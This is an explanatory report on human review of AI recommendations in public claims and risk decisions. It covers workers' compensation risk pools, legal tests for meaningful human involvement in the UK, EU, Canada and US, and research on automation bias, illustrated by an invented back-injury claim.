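# Human review of AI recommendations in public-sector claims and risk decisions

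## Where do people review AI recommendations on public claims and risks?

Governments decide whether an injury happened at work, whether a household qualifies for a benefit, whether a report of child neglect calls for a visit, and whether a defendant may go home before trial. Computer systems now contribute to many of these decisions by producing recommendations, such as a risk score, a warning flag, a proposed sum of money or a draft letter. The reviewer, who may be an official or a contractor's employee, accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation before the decision takes effect. Agencies usually describe the reviewer as the one who decides. Review is meaningful if the reviewer has the power, information, time and motive to reach a different result. If the reviewer signs but has no practical chance of changing anything, the review is nominal, and data protection law may treat the decision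 as solely automated.

Benefits and social insurance agencies handle very large numbers of claims. New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), dealt with around two million claims a year when it announced automatic approvals in 2018, according to its *Claims approval process*.

Local governments also run their own insurance. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury's *Workers’ Compensation for Local Government Entities in Tennessee* (2025) lists three ways a city, county or school district there can cover its employees' injuries: buy a policy from a commercial insurer, insure itself, or join a public entity risk pool. A pool is a not-for-profit body through which local governments insure one another, so one member's contributions can pay another's claims. Pools spread after commercial insurers abandoned the municipal market in the 1970s and again in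 the 1980s. The National League of Cities (2020) reported about 450 pools in the United States and Canada, and cited an estimate that at least 80 percent of the more than 90,000 US public entities belonged to one or more.

Private firms make many of the decisions for public programmes. Insurers under contract to Medicare, the American health programme for older people, approve or refuse treatment, and specialist companies administer claims for public entity pools. Berkley Risk's *Public Entity Pool* describes one such company, which supplies the staff and systems, including claims handling, for a pool of 1,200 members.

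Fraud flags, child protection scores and pretrial risk scores often concern people who have made no claim and may not know that a score exists. Police in Durham, England, began in 2017 to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor.

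### One back injury, from report to appeal

A single claim can prompt many recommendations. In an invented example, Ray Dolan, a 52-year-old mechanic in a city's vehicle garage, hurts his lower back lifting a gearbox. His city belongs to a risk pool that provides its workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for medical care and part of lost wages after an injury at work. *Pooling Basics* (2026), training material from the Association of Governmental Risk Pools (AGRiP), divides claim handling into six steps: receive the claim, determine coverage, investigate, evaluate responsibility, estimate the cost and choose a way to resolve it.

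At intake, the garage supervisor files an injury report. Software extracts the details, assigns codes for the body part and cause, and may already recommend accepting the claim. An adjuster, employed by the pool or its contractor to investigate and settle claims, sees the result.

In triage, the next step, a model scores how likely the claim is to become expensive, and the claims manager uses the score to choose an adjuster. The Intergovernmental Risk Management Agency (IRMA), a pool with more than 70 members around Chicago, has worked this way. Milliman's *Using predictive modeling to forecast large workers compensation costs*, a case study by the firm that supplied the software, describes a program that searches adjusters' notes for signs such as diabetes, opioid use or a scheduled scan. The program flags "jumper" claims, which look ordinary but will probably grow, and managers give those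 to more experienced staff. Dolan's report mentions a strain but no surgery, so his score is low and the file goes to a junior adjuster.

The medical records for a claim can run to several hundred pages, with a detail such as an old back complaint somewhere in the middle. A language model condenses them into a chronology for the adjuster and for the nurse who checks whether proposed treatment is necessary. Another program may compare the claim with known patterns of fraud and send any flags to an investigator.

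The pool must also set a reserve, the money it puts aside for the expected cost of the claim. Software proposes $12,000. The junior adjuster can approve that amount alone, but a larger reserve would need approval from a supervisor or an executive. First estimates can be badly wrong. In AGRiP's teaching example, a claim starts with a reserve of $9,000, reaches $880,000 after a preliminary investigation and ends four years later at $4.36 million.

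Eight weeks in, Dolan's surgeon requests an operation. Software recommends refusal on the ground that the damage predates the accident, and a language model drafts the letter. The adjuster sees both and signs. The refusal is an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the person concerned. A large settlement might instead have been decided by the pool's governing body or by its reinsurer, the company that insures the pool itself. Meanwhile, payments continue for the treatment already accepted. Bill-processing software proposes an amount for each invoice, and a payments clerk releases the money.

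Dolan appeals, and a hearing officer outside the pool reads the medical records, the letter and whatever Dolan's lawyer adds. The officer may well never see the score that sent the file to a junior adjuster in the first week.

### Which cases reach a person

Dolan's adjuster reviews the recommendation on each claim before it takes effect. Having a person review every case gives an agency at least one chance to catch each error, but it takes staff time.

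Many agencies reserve human review for cases that could end in an adverse decision. For example, ACC's *Claims approval technical summary* explains that the agency's system can approve a straightforward claim automatically or refer it to staff, but cannot decline one. RNZ (2018) reported that the system accepted 60 percent of 33,000 claims in its first week, which left about 13,200 for staff to decide. ACC had estimated that around 96 percent of its claims were straightforward. If that held that week, roughly nine in ten of the claims sent to staff were straightforward too, so ACC had set its threshold cautiously. The arrangement protects claimants from a refusal that no person has considered, but it does not address claims that the system wrongly accepts.

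An agency can check a sample of those. ACC's *Complete cover decision QA check* instructs staff to verify automatic acceptances that scored just above the threshold. ACC expected to drop this check once it had confidence in the system. Such a sample is good at finding borderline mistakes but will miss mistakes with high scores; a random sample would catch some of both. Risk pools also use samples, though at long intervals. AGRiP describes independent claims audits every three years, covering reserves, record-keeping and how claims ended. Such an audit may improve how the next claim is handled, but it comes late for Dolan's claim.

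Finally, human review may happen only after an appeal, so claimants determine which cases are reviewed. People who cannot understand the decision letter or cope with a hearing never reach the reviewer, and hardly anyone appeals an overpayment.

The reviewer's position matters because recommendations can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a pool receives 200 back-injury claims in a year, 10 of which will become expensive. Its triage tool flags 25 claims, including 8 of those 10. The other 17 flags are false positives, and the 2 expensive claims it misses, including Dolan's, are false negatives. The tool has classified 181 of the 200 claims correctly, yet about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. A reviewer who sees only the flagged files can clear the 17 false positives but will not see Dolan's claim.

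Published figures often cover only one kind of error. Milliman reports that its software identified 19 of IRMA's 20 largest claims within 30 days, which implies one false negative. The case study doesn't include a count of false positives, and a program that flagged every claim would have found all 20. False positives in triage mostly waste a senior adjuster's time, but in fraud detection or child protection they put innocent people under investigation.

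### What the reviewer has to check

A score, a rule and a paragraph of text call for different kinds of checking, even when all three appear on the same screen.

A score comes from a statistical model fitted to past cases. ACC's model used 12 million anonymised claims from 2010 to 2016 to estimate the probability that ACC would accept a given claim. An adjuster cannot redo that calculation by hand, but she can check the facts that went into it, consider whether the claimant differs from the past cases in a way that matters, and form her own view of the risk to compare with the score.

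Rules-based tools apply conditions written in advance, so a reviewer can in principle follow each step. EDPS counts them as automated decision-making whether or not they involve AI, and Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates why. The scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. A reviewer could confirm that the two figures differed without establishing that the person owed a debt. Reviewers of such tools therefore have to check both the data and whether the rule fits the law and the case.

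Text from a language model is perhaps the hardest kind of AI output to check, even though it is the easiest to read. Dolan's chronology could omit the decisive page of his records even if every statement in it is accurate, and nothing in the summary would show the omission. A vendor-sponsored article in Claims Journal (2026) warns that workers' compensation decision-makers who read only the AI summary miss the atypical injury or second illness that sets a claim apart. The reviewer can find the omission only by going back to the records, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

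### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give an influential account of the conditions a reviewer, such as the adjuster, must meet for her review to do any good. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call a person's oversight effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

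Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Dolan's adjuster has it if she can approve the operation against the recommendation and her approval stands. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence. A "reject" button would be one if a supervisor routinely restored every recommendation she rejected. Similarly, if a spending limit means that only an executive may approve the surgery, the adjuster's power depends on whether the executive reads her request.

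Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not perfectly, including what the system does, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Suppose Dolan's chronology lists a back complaint from nine years ago but leaves out a later note that he had recovered and returned to heavy lifting. An adjuster with only the chronology has no reason to doubt the refusal. She needs the original records and enough time to read them, and she may not have that time. Risk & Insurance's *From Automation to Augmentation* reports an industry survey in which 55 percent of workers' compensation adjusters said in 2026 that they had too many claims to manage, up from 40 percent a year earlier.

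A person with self-control can choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues include the capacity to keep paying attention, which exhaustion or very monotonous work can destroy. The adjuster may have full authority and the complete file and still click through her fortieth claim of the day without taking it in. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output, or to stop looking for problems, when other evidence points the other way. It is partly a problem of self-control and partly one of epistemic access.

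Fitting intentions are harder to observe. The adjuster must want to prevent a wrong result while giving due weight to other legitimate interests, such as the pool's money. Sterz and colleagues point to role conflicts, in which the same person has to guard against a system's errors and meet a target that conflicts with that task. An adjuster has such a conflict if her manager rates her on low costs and quick closures. AGRiP teaches that pools "look for ways to pay claims", which would be a fitting intention, but a contractor's staff may work under different incentives. Accountability may make an adjuster more careful if she has to explain her decisions, but if she has to file a report only when she departs from the recommendation, she has a reason to accept it.

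On this account, being morally responsible for an outcome means meeting all of the first three conditions. So if the contractor's system gave the adjuster no way to find the missing note, she was not responsible for the wrong refusal, even though she signed the letter. This is a problem for any agency that answers complaints by pointing to the signature.

The conditions define effectiveness but do not measure it, as their authors largely concede. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much is enough in a given setting. "Sufficient" knowledge, in particular, is whatever knowledge suffices to prevent the harm, and finding out how much that is may require a record of outcomes. The list is therefore better at identifying review that is only nominal, such as when an adjuster cannot change the result, than at certifying meaningful review. An adjuster who seems to meet all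 four conditions may still miss errors.

### What risk pools know about their contractors' AI

A pool cannot arrange human review of an AI recommendation that it does not know about. Much of the AI that pools use comes in other companies' products and services. For instance, the Alaska Public Risk Alliance chose an outside vendor's platform to run claims for its consolidated pools, as O'Donnell (2025) reported in *APRA Selects Klear.ai to Modernize Claims Operations*. In *Managing Use of AI by Service Providers*, an article for the pools' association, Gergen (2025) says pools should question their contractors about AI, including claims administrators, reinsurance brokers, and suppliers of underwriting and claims systems. She also reports that only one percent of pools in the association's survey that year had inventoried how their service providers use AI.

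The article does not give the number of respondents, so the figure is rough. Managers of a pool without an inventory may still know something about the tools in use, but the lack of inventories suggests that very few pools could list the recommendations that reach their adjusters. Any plan for review would have to begin with that list. *Five Myths and Truths About AI in Pooling* (Gergen, 2026) advises pools to set clear parameters for human oversight in claims and in underwriting (deciding which risks to cover and on what terms).

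Evidence on results is thin and mixed. Milliman credits its software with a fall of about 15 percent in the cost of individual claims at IRMA and a rise from 33 to 41 percent in the share of claims closed within 90 days. These are a vendor's before-and-after figures for one client, and they reflect the early assignment of senior staff as well as the score. In Australia, the state insurer icare rebuilt its workers' compensation claims around triage and automatic processing. An independent reviewer, Janet Dore, concluded in 2019 that the new model was the "primary driver" of the scheme's deteriorating performance, according to Insurance News' *icare's claims model blamed for workers' comp scheme decline*. The insurer accepted the recommendations within its control but disputed the overall picture, according to Insurance News' *icare challenges critical report*. Dore assessed the whole model,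 which also gave all new claims to a single agent and moved them to a new IT platform, so her finding is weak evidence about the triage tool alone. No published study appears to have measured how often adjusters in risk pools depart from a recommendation, or how often they are right to do so.

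## When does the law treat a decision as made by a person?

Data protection law in the UK and the EU gives people extra rights when a computer makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. A UK agency that makes a solely automated decision must tell the person about it, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human review it if they ask. These duties do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision, so claiming such involvement reduces an agency's work and legal risk.

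Only 1 percent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, suggests in its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), that this is because many systems keep some human involvement, so organisations call them "decision support". In recruitment, the ICO found that many employers who claimed to have human review carried it out inconsistently or superficially, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*.

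An agency that names a reviewer still has some legal duties. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that many decisions outside the special regime still carry duties of human review and transparency under wider law. A benefit claimant will usually have a right of appeal as well. But if the decision falls outside the regime, she loses an explanation of the automated result in her own case and a data protection right to have a person reconsider it.

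### The UK test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, with four new articles that took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rules cover only significant decisions, which have a legal effect on the person or affect them to a similar degree, as a refusal of benefit clearly does.

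The Act does not define "meaningful", but it names one factor that anyone applying the test must consider, which is how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, for example to produce a fraud score. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that declare human involvement meaningful or not in particular kinds of case. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion article written while the bill was before Parliament, objected that this power could legitimise approval by staff who lack the time or training to contribute.

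Parliament set a separate test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A reviewer who signed every file unread would pass that test, because she had the opportunity to do otherwise. Article 22A uses the word "meaningful" instead, which must require more than an opportunity to intervene.

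Most solely automated decisions are now lawful in the UK if the agency provides the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply when a decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. The agency needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also have a legal basis or be necessary for a contract. Disability and injury claims nearly always involve health data, so agencies that handle them have more to gain than most from showing that a person decided.

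### What the draft guidance requires of a reviewer

On 31 March 2026 the regulator published draft guidance on the new articles. One chapter, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, and should be able to influence that outcome. She should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. She should also consider the data and factors behind the decision.

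These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If this guidance had applied to ACC, the New Zealand accident insurer, its checks on a sample of automatic approvals would not have made the rest human decisions. Approvals count too, because granting a benefit has a legal effect. A decision does not become human because people designed the system or typed in the data. The reviewer must act before the agency applies the decision, while she can still change it, and the agency should record what she did.

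The ICO gives the example of an employee who receives a warning for lateness. The clocking-in system flags the late arrivals, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue the warning. This is meaningful involvement, but an easy case, because the manager can read the arrival times directly. The adjuster in the invented example of Ray Dolan's back claim would have a harder task. She has a recommendation to refuse surgery and a computer-written chronology that leaves out a note of his earlier recovery. If the software relied on the same chronology, she could consider all the data "on which the decision was based" and still never see the note.

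The draft sets a higher standard for review after a complaint. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a person who reconsiders a solely automated decision should have the original facts and must also weigh any new evidence from the person affected. The ICO calls this later review "human intervention", as distinct from the "human involvement" that keeps a decision out of the regime. An adjuster held to this standard would be more likely to see the missing note, but only if Dolan complained and produced it.

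The five criteria match two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight fairly well: the power to change the result and sufficient knowledge. They omit the reviewer's attention and motives, and set no minimum time per case. The regulator had gone further on motive in 2019, when it said that reviewers must feel confident they will not be penalised for overriding the system (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). In the same post, it warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed the case.

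The guidance on automated decisions was still a draft on 13 November 2026, when the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), described it as "forthcoming". The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026) and became the Information Commission at the end of September. The previous version stays in place until the new one is final, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice, which Leiu, in *Automated decision-making* (2026), expected before the end of the year. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

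### The disability benefit matching tool

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a tool that would be a good test of Article 22A. People claiming Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose health limits their work, enter their medical conditions on an online form. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, the official record, describes a tool that helps agents match those conditions. The tool finds the closest match in the department's incapacity reference guide, according to Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*. Software then registers the claim, and an agent reviews the case and decides whether to award the benefit.

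On this account, the tool does well on timing and authority, because the agent acts before any award and has the power to decide. She presumably has the claimant's own words on the form, which makes a wrong match easier to spot than a wrong risk score. The remaining questions are how well she is trained and whether she really considers the evidence. The department says in The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* that agents do not "simply accept the result". But Computer Weekly reports that the department acknowledges in its own risk assessment that they might, and that their decisions would then be less meaningful.

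The published figures do not settle the matter. The first version of the tool, used from 2020 to 2024, found the correct match in only 35 percent of cases and agents had to correct the rest, according to Big Brother Watch's *Unreliable AI usage by DWP risks vulnerable people* (2025). So many corrections suggest that agents were checking. The department now reports 87 percent correct matches, according to GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions*. If agents find errors in only about one case in eight, they have less reason to expect one in the next case than when most matches were wrong. The 87 percent could also mislead if the department counts a match as correct whenever the agent leaves it unchanged, because careless agents would then make the tool look more accurate.

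GB News also reports that the department estimates a saving of 42,500 hours over more than 780,000 cases, or about three minutes a case. That is roughly the time an agent would save by not having to look up a condition and type it in, and nothing in the estimate suggests that anyone has cut the case review itself. On the available evidence, the award looks like a human decision on paper. To confirm that it is one in practice, the department would need to know how many wrong matches its agents miss.

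A high volume of decisions can also be evidence that people were not meaningfully involved. In a letter before legal action published by Public Law Project (2024), the Work Rights Centre argued that the number of Universal Credit payments the DWP had suspended suggested that caseworkers were not meaningfully involved. It also relied on the DWP's correspondence with the centre's clients and the department's answers to MPs and charities. The inference from volume depends on how many caseworkers there are. Ten thousand suspensions a month would be two or three per caseworker each working day with 200 caseworkers, but more than 20 with 20 caseworkers.

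### When someone else's score is the decision

The EU has kept the stricter rule that the UK abandoned. Article 22 of the GDPR in effect prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Public agencies will mostly need authorisation by law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone.

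European regulators said in 2017 guidelines that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber's dismissal of drivers. Computer Weekly reports that the court found no meaningful human input, partly because the employees involved did not necessarily know enough to add anything to the machine's suggestion. In a separate case, the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

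Often one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a poor score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. It argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. But the referring German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise neither company would owe the applicant the full protection of Article 22, because the scoring agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

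A contractor that sells fraud scores to a benefits agency is in much the same position as SCHUFA. The judgment concerned contracts, so whether it extends to public benefits is arguable, but the gap in protection would be the same. It is also unclear how much an official must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". An official who follows 98 percent of a contractor's scores may be deferring to them, or she may be checking each one and finding that nearly all are right. To tell which, a court would need to know what happened in the cases where the score was wrong. British courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

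### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies even when a person clearly makes the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act links especially to systems that give people recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Critics object that such rules rest on weak evidence that people can do what the law requires.

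The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's preamble mentions protection in cases of illness and industrial accidents, so a state accident insurer's claims system would probably be covered. A tool that only selects claimants for a fraud investigation is harder to classify, since an investigation does not itself reduce a benefit.

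The list covers private insurance more narrowly. It includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but it does not mention claims handling. A private insurer's AI system that recommends refusing a claim could therefore fall outside this entry, even though a similar system for deciding a public benefit would be high-risk.

A provider can also argue that a listed system does not pose a significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task for a human decision. Matching medical conditions might be such a task. But the exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, so most risk scores do not qualify.

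These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make certain older systems comply.

### Delegation and fettering

Courts were asking who had really made a decision long before data protection law existed. The administrative law rules they developed apply to public bodies whether or not a decision counts as solely automated.

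If a statute gives a power to a particular official or body, nobody else may exercise it unless the law allows the power to be passed on. Breaking this rule is called unlawful delegation. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig for gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The English High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though the housing minister had signed it. An official who refuses a claim whenever the software recommends refusal is open to the same criticism.

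Legislatures can authorise a computer to make decisions. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer for which an official is responsible to make many of the Secretary of State's decisions. A claimant would have little basis for arguing that such a decision was unlawfully delegated, although the data protection safeguards would still apply.

Without such a provision, an automated output may not count as a decision, which can hurt the person who relied on it. In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered details into a template, and the system produced a letter that appeared to waive interest on a debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that no decision to waive the interest had been made, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the taxpayer still owed it.

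Fettering of discretion means treating a policy or guide as binding when the law requires judgment in each case. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), the Board refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. The company therefore received nothing for its gas cylinders, which cost about £20 each, although it had spent more than £4 million on them. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. It held that a public body may have a firm rule as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

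A cut-off score can become a rule of this kind even if no one adopted it as policy. An official who refuses every claim with a fraud score above 80, and will not hear why a particular claim is different, has fettered her discretion. She has not done so if she starts from the score but considers the claimant's explanation, even if she nearly always agrees with the software.

Claimants will have difficulty proving that an official deferred to the software, because an official who read the file and agreed with the software would send the same letter. The older cases also concern ministers and written policies, so a court would have to extend them to software by analogy.

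### Canada and the United States

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid the directive by adding a reviewer. The department completes a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. A human must make the final decision at the two highest levels, while the system may decide alone at the lower two. The department also states in the questionnaire whether it will log when staff override the system.

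US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact, with or without human oversight, when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Its examples include decisions on access to federal benefits. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide suitable human oversight, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind state agencies or local risk pools, and separate rules govern insurers' denials of treatment.

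### The requirements compared

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Timing | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR Article 22A, with the ICO's draft guidance | Discretion to alter the decision | Training in the system's logic, limitations and risks | Data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision applies to the person | How the human took part |
| EU GDPR Article 22, with the 2017 guidelines | Authority to change the decision | Competence to change it | All relevant data | During the decision | Degree and stage of human involvement, in the impact assessment |
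| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to disregard, reverse or stop | Competence, training and support | Output the overseer can interpret, and the system's limits | While the system is in use | System logs, for at least six months |
| Delegation and fettering | The lawful decision-maker must decide | No general standard | Anything relevant, including new arguments | Before the decision | No general rule |
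| Canada's directive, two highest levels | A human makes the final decision | Training in the system | Documentation on how the system works | Before the final decision | Questionnaire asks about a log of overrides |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight suited to the use | Training and assessment of operators | Enough to interpret the output | During use, with human review on appeal where appropriate | Impact assessment |

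None of these rules expressly requires an agency to prove that its reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Canada and the United States come closest, since both require agencies to test their systems and monitor the results, but a system can perform well on average even if its reviewers add nothing. The ICO's draft advises agencies to track how often reviewers change a decision after someone challenges it. That advice applies only to solely automated decisions, so an agency that claims to have meaningful review from the start is not similarly expected to measure that review.

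## Why do reviewers accept wrong recommendations?

A reviewer can have all the authority, training and information that these rules require and still accept a recommendation that the evidence contradicts. Automation bias usually develops from the sensible habit of following advice that is nearly always right. This habit saves effort and gives good results, and it does harm only in the few cases where the advice is wrong.

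Deferring to the software can even lead to fewer mistakes when a reviewer disagrees with it. Suppose claims software is right in 95 percent of claims, an adjuster working alone is right in 80 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, the software will be right and the adjuster wrong in 19 claims out of 100, and the reverse will happen in 4. An adjuster who defers in all 23 disagreements will make fewer mistakes than one who always keeps her own answer. But she will also correct none of the software's errors, so her review won't improve the decisions. To be useful, she has to identify the 4 claims where the software is wrong, which means looking at evidence that it missed or misread.

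### Cockpits and control rooms

Researchers first noticed the problem among people who supervise machines. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) traces the concept to airline cockpits, where crews used automation as a "decision short-cut". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating industrial plants such as refineries leaves operators to monitor for rare failures, which they do badly, and takes away the practice they would need to step in. A 2012 review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found automation bias in many fields. In the clinical studies whose results they could combine, wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. If unaided clinicians made 20 wrong decisions in 100, clinicians with wrong advice would make about 25.

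### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as the use of automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". Under this definition, a reviewer's mistake begins before she makes a decision, when she stops looking for information because the system has already recommended an answer.

Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt. Ray Dolan's adjuster would make this error by signing the refusal of his back operation even though his records note his earlier recovery. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Dolan's low triage score could cause this error, because a junior adjuster who sees no warning on the file has little reason to ask whether Dolan might need surgery.

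A 2000 laboratory study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick suggests that people make errors of omission because their vigilance lapses, and errors of commission because they fail to take contrary information into account and believe the computer's judgment is superior. If this holds for claims work, reminding an adjuster that the software makes mistakes might help her question a refusal, but it would help less with unflagged claims, because she would see nothing on the screen to make her suspicious.

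People also search less when checking is hard. Lyell and Coiera, whose work Kazim and Tomlinson review, found that automation bias can arise even when a person has only one task, particularly if verifying that the automation is working correctly is complicated. An adjuster can check a date of injury in seconds, but if the software reports that the records contain no sign of recovery, she has to read all of them to confirm it. Heavy workloads make this worse, even for people who don't much trust the system, and having too little to do can as well.

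Studies also suggest that people examine a system's output more closely when missing a problem would be serious. This may help pilots catch errors, but the adjuster may see a wrong refusal as just another routine letter, however serious it is for Dolan.

### Anchoring on a number

A reviewer who rejects a recommendation may still be influenced by it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked participants to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. They had anchored on the number, meaning they started from it and adjusted too little.

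The estimates differed by 20 points when the anchors differed by 55, so the gap between the estimates was a little over a third of the gap between the anchors. If the same proportion applied to claims reserves, an adjuster who saw a proposal of $12,000 for Dolan's claim would set aside about $10,000 less than if the software had proposed $40,000. Experienced adjusters with a file in front of them are probably less suggestible than people guessing at an unfamiliar fact. But they also have some reason to take a proposed reserve seriously, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, which is obviously irrelevant to the question.

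Anchoring can also affect reviewers who override a recommendation. An adjuster who would have set a reserve of $30,000 on her own might raise the proposed $12,000 reserve to $18,000 and feel that she had used her own judgment. The pool would record an override, but most of the error would remain.

### Who gets the blame

An adjuster who suspects a mistake may have more to lose by overriding the software than by following it. If she approves Dolan's operation against the software's advice and it proves unnecessary, the cost appears beside her name in the pool's accounts. If she wrongly refuses the operation, she can say that she followed the system, and the mistake will probably come to light only if Dolan appeals.

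Suppose an adjuster expects one unit of blame for mistakenly accepting a recommendation and three for mistakenly overriding one. If she thinks the probability that a recommendation is wrong is *p*, her expected blame is *p* if she accepts it and 3 × (1 − *p*) if she overrides it. These are equal when *p* is 0.75. If she wants to minimize blame, she will therefore override only when she is more than 75 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong. If both mistakes brought equal blame, the threshold would be 50 percent.

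In a 2000 study by Skitka and her colleagues, participants made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An agency that asks staff to explain only their overrides holds them accountable for disagreeing with the recommendation instead. The size of this effect in real claims offices is unknown, and in some jobs officials may be blamed more for agreeing, for instance when they accept a low risk score and someone is later hurt.

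### The Dutch school board experiments

The experiments most often cited about public officials come from the Netherlands. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three studies with a total of 2,854 participants between February 2020 and February 2021. They asked participants to imagine they were school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each of three teachers, participants read a personnel officer's evaluation and saw a number predicting how well the teacher would perform. The prediction conflicted with the other evidence. The researchers told one group that an algorithm had produced the number and another group that a human expert had.

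Three studies did not find automation bias. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm about as often as the human expert, and the small differences were not statistically significant. In the third, 1,345 civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert.

This result is narrow because the experiments tested whether people defer more to a computer than to a human expert, which is a stricter test than whether they follow a computer against the evidence. If half the participants had followed a misleading score whether it came from a computer or a human expert, the comparison would have shown no automation bias, even though those participants would have dismissed the wrong teacher. For an agency about to put a score on every file, the effect of having a score matters at least as much as the effect of its source.

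The second study also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow a recommendation more readily when it matches the reviewer's existing beliefs about a person or group. The researchers gave the teacher with the lowest prediction either a traditionally Dutch or a traditionally Moroccan name. Participants were more likely to act on the low prediction when the name was Moroccan. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

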